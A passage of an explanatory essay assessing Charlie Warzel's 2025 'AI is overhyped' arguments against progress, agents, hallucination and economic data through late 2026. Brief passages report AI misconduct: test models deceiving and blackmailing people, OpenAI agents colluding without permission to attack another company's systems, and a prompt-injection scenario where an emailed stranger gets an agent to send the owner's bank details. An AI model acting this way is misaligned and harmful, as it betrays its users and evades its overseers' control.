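None of these readers mentioned a change of mind. They responded only to the essay, and the Hype Theater hosts were interested in a shift in the press as a whole.

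### The case that progress had not slowed

People who expected fast progress objected to the general mood that August but did not name Warzel. The journalist Garrison Lovely made the most detailed case in his newsletter, Obsolete. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* responds to New Scientist, the Financial Times and Newport's New Yorker article. Lovely mainly objects that critics were comparing GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, whereas in 2023 they had compared GPT-4 with technology from before the boom. He argues that a fair test would compare GPT-5 with GPT-4.

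GPT-5 was a large improvement over GPT-4. It could handle 400,000 tokens at a time, up from 33,000, at less than a tenth of the price per token. It scored 69 out of 100 on a composite of leading benchmarks, compared with 25 for GPT-4. On a set of real programming problems, GPT-5 solved 65%, while a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8%. On difficult mathematics, GPT-5 Pro scored nearly 97%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, from 2024. The mathematics comparison overstates the improvement a little, because it sets the premium version of the new model against the standard version of the old one.

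Lovely says some tests showed only modest gains because a model cannot score above 100%. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was much smaller in percentage points than the previous one, but it cut the failure rate fivefold, from 33% to 6.6%.

Lovely prefers a measure without a ceiling. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the programming tasks that a model completes half the time. Its figures were nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The length of task therefore grew about 33-fold between the first two models and about 27-fold between the second two, which Lovely concedes may be a relative slowdown. He concedes too much, because the second gap was also shorter. If the length of task goes from h₁ to h₂ over t months,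 the time it takes to double is

T = t / log₂(h₂/h₁)

METR's figures imply a doubling time of about 6.7 months over the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and about 6.1 months over the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By this measure, progress was slightly faster in the period leading up to GPT-5, the supposed disappointment.

Even if models were improving this quickly, Warzel and many others could have missed it. Lovely argues the biggest recent advances were in mathematics and programming, where people outside those fields rarely see them. These advances came from "reasoning" models, which spend longer working through a problem before they answer, and which OpenAI had released under other names. By the time it released a model called GPT-5, regular users already had much of the improvement. Technical bugs made the launch worse, as did OpenAI's decision to withdraw all its older models without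 warning.

Lovely admits that benchmarks may exaggerate what models can do in practice. In one METR experiment, AI tools seemed to slow programmers down even though the programmers thought the tools were helping. Warzel could cite this and add that models may still be unreliable at ordinary jobs even if the length of the tasks they can complete doubles twice a year. He could also argue that reasoning models were a research advance, so progress had needed a leap, as he said. But that leap had arrived the year before, and he gave no reason to think it would be the last.

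Mowshowitz accepted more of the disappointment. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* he agreed that OpenAI had botched and overhyped the release, and that the direct step from its previous models was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He also thought GPT-5 should modestly lower people's estimates of how soon AI could take over AI research. But he worried that officials in Washington would conclude that progress had stopped. Lovely had the same fear, and noted that Donald Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, declared the doomers wrong two days after the launch. Both thought an AI revolution was still on its way and feared that society would stop preparing for it. Warzel, by contrast, feared that society would prepare for a revolution that never came.

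### The doomers, three days later

The Atlantic itself published something close to a reply on 21 August, though it wasn't written as one. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) interviewed people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe and found them harder to dismiss than before. One of them, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Wong that he does not save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around.

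Wong used some of the same material as Warzel, including Grok's tirade and the chatbot users who had lost touch with reality. He added the Olympiad result and simulated tests in which models had deceived and blackmailed people. Warzel saw the breakdowns as part of the harm done by an overhyped product. Wong thought they might also be early signs of a technology that its makers cannot control, since a company that can't stop a chatbot from encouraging a delusion has little basis for claiming it can manage a much more powerful system.

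Warzel and Wong held similar views on the state of the technology. In Wong's own tests, GPT-5 could not reliably count the letter B in "blueberry", and two people who co-wrote "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of AI wiping out humanity, told him they now expected superintelligence later than they had before. He also quoted the computer scientist Deborah Raji, who argued that an AI model in a hospital or school is dangerous precisely because of its shortcomings, a point that fits Warzel's view. Wong thought the best reason to listen to the doomers was political, because a tiny number of people were shaping a consequential technology with very little public oversight, whether or not the models improved.

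Wong later became more alarmed. His Atlantic article "It May Be Time to Panic About AI", which Brian Holmes (2026) reposted to a mailing list the following August, dated the start of the crisis to September 2024, when OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. That was eleven months before Warzel wrote that such systems would need a research leap.

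## What he has said since, and how the 2025 claims have held up

At the end of October 2025, about ten weeks after the essay, Warzel returned to its economic argument in "Here's How the AI Crash Happens", written with Wong for The Atlantic. The opening, which Briefly's *Here's How the AI Crash Happens* reprints, describes a group of Amazon data centres where Anthropic trains and runs its models. The site was far from complete, but by one estimate it already needed more than 500 megawatts, as much power as hundreds of thousands of American homes use.

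The two writers call America's position "a sort of benevolent hostage situation". In a passage that NextDraft's *Crash and Learn?* quotes, they write that AI-related spending was contributing more to economic growth than all consumer spending. By another calculation, AI-related spending accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Since the launch of ChatGPT, technology companies had grown from 22% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to about a third, though their share of the index's profits had hardly changed.

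The article's case for a crash depends on this gap between what companies spend on AI and what they earn from it. OpenAI had probably taken in $4 billion the year before and lost $5 billion. A McKinsey report found that nearly 80% of companies using AI saw no significant effect on their profits. If such customers gave up on AI, the companies building it would lose the income that was supposed to justify the data centres, and the rest of the economy would no longer benefit from the construction boom.

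Wong and Warzel also worry about success, because companies that deliver what they promise may wipe out countless jobs before anyone has time to adapt. In August, Warzel had called the "good enough" scenario the only one that didn't sound insane, but here he and Wong present a revolutionary technology as one of two outcomes that readers should worry about. They expect painful disruption "in all scenarios", which leaves out the duller possibility that AI pays off slowly and some investors lose their money.

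Warnings of a bubble were common by then, even among people who expected a great deal from AI. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund had voiced alarm. Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google and Altman had acknowledged a bubble while remaining optimistic about the technology.

### Coding agents

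In *The AI-Panic Cycle* (2026), a Galaxy Brain podcast episode from 20 February 2026, Warzel said that winter had brought the first paradigm shift in AI since the chatbots. He attributed it to coding agents, models that carry out a series of tasks on a computer by themselves, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A user could tell such a program to clear an inbox, pay a credit card bill or book a flight to Fiji, and it would often do the job quite well. Warzel called agents far from perfect but "a genuine step forward", and thought they could automate many aspects of white-collar work.

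Warzel, who called himself a "total boob" with no technical skill, said he had installed Claude Code and used it to update his blog. He liked that he was telling a computer to do the things computers do, rather than asking a language model to imitate a therapist. His earlier examples of useful AI had been summaries and study guides, which a person still has to read and act on, whereas Claude Code did the work itself.

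Warzel left out the reasoning models of 2024, perhaps because of his idea of a paradigm shift. He said ChatGPT had been one because it made the usefulness of language models "more legible to people outside the tech industry". Reasoning models mostly impressed mathematicians and programmers, whereas anyone can appreciate an agent that books a flight.

His guest was Anil Dash, an entrepreneur who has worked in technology for more than 25 years and advised the Obama White House on digital strategy. Dash had dismissed most of the previous few years' announcements as "BS" but agreed that this advance was more than another 2% improvement. He said that agents had been succeeding at well-defined tasks more often than not since about November.

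Much of the conversation was about the panic that followed. On 10 February an AI executive, Matt Shumer, had published a long post on X called "Something Big Is Happening", which drew more than 83 million views in six days by X's count. Shumer wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical part of his job, and compared the moment to February 2020, just before the Covid shutdowns. Warzel noted that Shumer had money and a career in the industry, and thought the comparison made the industry's products sound important enough to be dangerous, which was "just good marketing".

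Warzel took the public's fears more seriously than he took Shumer's analogy. People worried about jobs, the sums invested and how quickly companies were adopting the tools, and Warzel argued that none of these worries requires a belief in AGI. An employer who wants higher profits can use a mediocre agent as a reason to cut staff. This is close to the "good enough" scenario, except that a more capable agent gives the employer a better excuse.

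Dash also explained why giving an agent more freedom can be reckless. A program called OpenClaw lets an agent run on someone's own computer, with access to the accounts and passwords they give it. The agent can then list every unanswered message in a Gmail account, for example. But its instructions and the emails it reads are both in plain English, so a stranger could email it to ask for the owner's bank details, and it might send them. People called the most permissive way of running such agents "YOLO mode".

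In a later post, *Talking through the tech reckoning*, Dash (2026) wrote that it was important to resist the idea that big commercial AI products are inevitable, but that trying to stop ordinary people from using language models would not work. Dash would prefer many small, independent models built for particular purposes, and compared them to home cooking as an answer to fast food. On the podcast, Dash estimated that most technology workers find AI interesting and powerful but absurdly overhyped. The estimate is one well-connected person's impression, but the view it attributes to those workers also fairly describes Warzel's position that February.

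The episode included a less enthusiastic account of agents from the writer Jasmine Sun. Using Claude Code had made Sun realise "how many of my problems are not software shaped", and playing with it had delayed an article by a week.

### "It's us"

By the summer of 2026 the heads of AI companies were making bigger claims than those Warzel had mocked a year earlier. In *AI is a Mass-Delusion Event*, Warzel had suggested that Altman might be hedging because progress was hitting limits. Altman wasn't hedging in July 2026, when he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines drive change too quickly for people to predict or control it.

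Altman's words are weak evidence, since he has always had a product to sell. Axios gave more weight to what people in the industry were doing. Demis Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to concentrate on AGI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several top researchers to found Discovery Loop, a company that aimed to eventually automate scientific discovery. People don't usually give up such roles for something they consider a marketing slogan, although a boom is also a good time to start a company.

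Wong and Warzel answered this talk in "The Singularity Is Not What It Seems", published in The Atlantic late that summer. It opens with an incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together without permission and attacked another company's systems. They argue that a kind of singularity may already be here, but that people made it through the incentives they set, the money they invested and the safeguards they neglected. Their examples include students handing in AI-written papers and teachers returning AI-written feedback, politicians using synthetic versions of their own voices, and towns that feel powerless against enormous data centres. They cite an estimate that AI spending had produced about a third of US economic growth so far that year.

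The essay ends with the line "It's not God in the machine; it's us." Warzel had used the image before, when he described "good enough" AI as neither "God in the machine" nor vaporware (products that never appear). In 2026 he and Wong described agents capable enough to do serious damage, and they blamed the people who had deployed them. Warzel had blamed Musk for Grok on similar grounds, and Facebook's engineers long before that.

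One critic of the essay accepted that people were responsible but thought Wong and Warzel had confused the investment cycle with the technology cycle. Railway investors lost fortunes, but the railways stayed. The fibre-optic cable laid during the telecoms bubble remained after it burst, and the internet survived the dot-com crash. A crash in AI might even spread the technology, because bankrupt builders would leave behind a lot of cheap computing power. The critic also noted that fake news and manipulated pictures were enormous problems before ChatGPT. Warzel spent years reporting on those problems and would be unlikely to disagree.

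As the historical comparison shows, if AI shares collapsed, Warzel could say that investors had been deluded about profits, but he would need other evidence to say that they had been deluded about what the models can do. The comparison is less reassuring about what a crash would leave behind, because cable remains useful for decades while computer chips go out of date in a few years. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Thompson that chips make up about 60% of the cost of a data centre for the biggest companies.

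### Progress and the "research leap"

Warzel's doubt that the models would evolve without a research leap has held up worst. In August 2025 he also wondered whether they would ever develop the "creative ingenuity" behind human intelligence. He had been left feeling unmoored by, among other things, a billionaire who claimed to be close to breakthroughs in physics from talking to a chatbot.

On 8 September 2026, less than 13 months later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that, in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a smooth outside force can make the fluid's speed become infinite. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished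 work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much of the ingenuity can be credited to the agents.

In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company describes the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. It is hard to describe this work as only arranging plausible text.

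Another test suggests that the improvement goes beyond mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments where it has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a run verified by ARC Prize, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a software setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, which is nearly 30 points lower but still a large gain in eight months.

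Warzel did allow for a research leap, and one could argue that agents were it. An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, a program runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. Underneath, it is still predicting tokens. The loop makes small improvements in reliability matter much more than they do in a chat. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing n steps is

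P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes a 50-step task about 22% of the time, and raising the per-step rate to 99% raises that to about 61%. The formula is too simple, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. But it shows how ordinary progress can look like a sudden jump to someone who only sees whether the job got done, which fits Dash's account of agents that became good enough around November.

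Neither reading gives the 2025 claim much support. If agents were the leap, it arrived about three months after Warzel wrote that he saw no sign of one. If they came from steady improvement, the models evolved without a leap.

A better defence of his view is that the models have advanced most in work that a computer can check. It can check every line of a formal proof, so thousands of agents can fail repeatedly, wasting only time and money. Nobody can check a diagnosis or a magazine article that way. The models also haven't produced the cancer cures that Warzel listed among the industry's promises. Someone whose job involves neither proofs nor programs could still reasonably find AI "good enough" in late 2026.

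### Hallucination

Warzel also asked what would happen if the models never stopped hallucinating. He mentioned a health-care chatbot that made up body parts and a tool at the US Food and Drug Administration that made up studies. Models still hallucinate, but how often now depends heavily on the model.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, which it calls the "hallucination rate". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates from October tests of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

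A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. In simplified form, the rate is

H = W / (W + A)

where W is the number of questions the model gets wrong and A is the number it declines to answer. Correct answers don't enter into it. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60% of the questions. One with a rate of 59% would give false answers to about 24% of all the questions, and one with a rate of 4% would do so for fewer than 2%. A model could also score a perfect zero by refusing to answer anything, so the rate says nothing about how much a model knows.

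Guessing is the right thing to measure for the harms that worried Warzel. A drug reviewer can work with a tool that reports it found no study, but may not notice an invented one. The 4% result suggests that developers can train a model to hold back rather than guess. The model with the 59% result also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so greater ability does not by itself stop a model from guessing.

### The economy

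Warzel's economic claims have held up better, though some of the numbers he used have not. The October 2025 article cited projections of $375 billion in global AI spending that year and $500 billion in 2026. Both now look low. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's October 2026 figures. Some of that money goes to things other than AI.

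The 92% is more misleading. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The 92% matches a calculation Furman published in September 2025, but that was for investment in information-processing equipment and software, which is a different measure, so both figures can be right.

One figure is a share of growth, and the other is an addition to the size of the economy. If the economy grows by 1% and one kind of spending contributes 0.9 percentage points, that spending accounts for 90% of growth. If the economy grows by 3%, the same contribution accounts for 30%. A very high share can therefore be a sign that the rest of the economy was weak, as it was in early 2025.

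Imports explain most of the remaining difference. GDP is

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

where C is consumer spending, I investment, G government spending, X exports and M imports. When an American company buys a chip from abroad, I and M rise by the same amount and GDP doesn't change. A calculation that looks only at investment counts the whole purchase. Take a data centre that costs $100 million, with Kedrosky's 60% going on chips. If all the chips came from abroad, investment would rise by $100 million but GDP by at most $40 million. Furman finds that most of the money in the boom does go on imports.

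Other estimates fall in between. Kedrosky told Thompson that spending on data centres probably accounted for half of growth in the first half of 2025. The figure of a third, which Wong and Warzel cited in 2026, comes from the bank ING, which acknowledges that it may overstate AI's part. These are all shares of growth, and none shows that the economy would have shrunk by that much without AI.

Furman's smaller figure weakens the idea that AI was holding up the American economy. But Furman also calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large", which supports Warzel. More than a year after the "good enough" essay, models that could solve famous problems in mathematics had not clearly made the average American worker more productive. New technologies often take years to raise productivity, because companies have to reorganise around them, but Warzel's scenario would look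 roughly like this too.

No crash had come by early December 2026. The Bank of England warned in late November that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. Warzel's phrase "ticking time bomb" describes a similar risk more dramatically.

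The damage from a fall in share prices might still be smaller than the phrase suggests. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, uses the standard estimate that people cut their spending by about two cents for every dollar they lose in shares. A loss of $10 trillion would then reduce consumption by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. That would slow the economy considerably, but probably wouldn't push a healthy one into recession. Losses on housing, which made up half of the fall in wealth in 2008, reduce spending at least twice as much per dollar.

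Bivens also thought the financing behind AI was less fragile than the financing behind the housing bubble. This part of the reassurance is more doubtful, because the estimate of two cents on the dollar covers lost household spending but not what happens when companies can't repay their debts. By October 2026, according to The Next Web, the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in.
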